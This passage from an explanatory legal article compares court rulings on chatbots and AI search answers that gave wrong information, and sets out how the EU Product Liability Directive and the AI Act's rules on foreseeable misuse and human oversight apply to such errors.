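The court ruled that the AI has no legal status of its own and that its promise to pay did not bind the company. According to Song and Wang, the company had taken reasonable care by using common technical measures to improve accuracy and by reminding users that answers might be wrong. Gowling WLG reports that the ruling is final because neither side appealed. Song and Wang date the ruling to December 2025, but Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026.

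### Which facts made the difference

| Case | Who complained | Subject of the output | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A customer who relied on it | The airline's own refund rules | The customer |
| Hamm | A consumer association | The clinic's own doctors | The association |
| Munich | The publishers it accused | Supposed scams | The publishers, on most points |
| Berlin | A perfume company | Cheaper imitations of its perfumes | Google |
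| Georgia | The radio host it accused | Somebody else's lawsuit | OpenAI |
| Hangzhou | A user | A university campus | The chatbot's developer |

Both companies whose chatbots gave wrong information about their own business lost their cases. That is reasonable, because customers have no better source for an airline's refund rules than the airline itself, which can check its chatbot's answers against those rules. The maker of a general chatbot has a better excuse for not knowing about a particular campus, because its chatbot answers questions on all kinds of subjects.

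The reader's knowledge mattered most in the Georgia case. Riehl had the document that disproved the answer, while Moffatt had only a link and no reason to doubt the airline. A search user who sees a confidently worded warning about a publisher is closer to Moffatt's position than Riehl's.

Different rules on fault explain much of the remaining difference between the rulings. The courts in Georgia and Hangzhou asked whether the company had been careless, so warnings and efforts to improve accuracy counted in its favour. German law doesn't require fault for an order to stop making a false statement, so Google's investment in quality was no defence in Munich, though it might have mattered in a claim for damages.

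Six cases under several different laws can't show how much each fact affected the outcome. They also don't settle what happens to people misled by an AI search answer that isn't about them. The Munich ruling protects companies accused in an AI overview. A patient who skipped an appointment because an overview about liver tests reassured them would need a different legal basis for a claim, and would have to prove that the overview caused the harm.

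### The EU's new rules on defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may give some people who rely on a wrong output a claim. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software, even if people use it only over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

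Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's presentation and instructions, the needs of its intended users, and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's introductory text, reasonably foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. A hospital's software supplier could therefore struggle to argue that nurses should never have relied on a summary if it was obvious that busy nurses would.

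The same text says warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also can't exclude its liability in its terms of use. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so someone who ignored a clear and specific warning might receive less.

The directive covers only these harms to individuals: death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses, which would rule out many of the best-known AI errors.

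| Wrong output | Harm | Within the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of a patient's record omits an allergy | A severe reaction to a drug | Yes, if the software was defective |
| An agent deletes someone's family photos | The cost of recovering them | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| An agent deletes a company's customer records | Lost business data | No |
| An airline's chatbot misstates a refund rule | A more expensive ticket | No |
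| A search answer calls an honest publisher a scam | Lost reputation and sales | No |

Moffatt and the Munich publishers would still have to rely on other laws. The directive also doesn't compensate people for lost data that they can restore at no cost, such as photos saved in a backup.

Bad advice that leads to an injury is the hardest case. The directive counts software as a product but excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product.

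A chatbot's maker could argue that a dangerous answer about a headache is also just information. The injured person could reply that the chatbot's software produced the answer, whereas a newspaper prints what an author wrote, so the fault lies in how the product works. The injured person's argument seems better, especially for software sold to give medical advice, but the directive doesn't settle the question.

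Claims may be easier to prove than they used to be. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person making the claim shows that the defect or link is likely. This gives companies a reason to keep a record of what each user saw.

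The old rules may not always cover features that companies released earlier. The directive's introductory text treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change, even if the change comes through a software update. Replacing the model behind an old feature might count as a substantial modification.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, mainly sets rules for companies on preventing harm. The Munich court found that the publishers could not bring a claim of their own under the Act, but could complain to a regulator and also use other laws.

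The EU AI Act's duties on foreseeable misuse apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those intended for screening job applicants, marking exams or assessing people's credit. The developer must assess and reduce the risks of both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that may result from predictable human behaviour. The developer's instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to harm.

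Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias. The developer must design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard it, and stop the system. An employer that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness is the weakest of these safeguards, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial scored lower when given flawed advice. The authority to reject an output may help more, but only if employers also give people time to use it. A recruiter who must process 200 applications a day may never overrule the software, even if allowed to.

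The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Most search answers, news summaries and shop chatbots are not high-risk, so these duties won't apply to them even then. Their makers mainly have to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but Moffatt would not have learned from such a notice that the refund rule was wrong.

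The act also covers companies that use a general tool for a purpose its maker did not intend. For example, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a system for ranking job applicants can take on the developer's legal duties. To avoid this, an employer has to know how its staff use the chatbot, which may be harder than writing a policy against such use.
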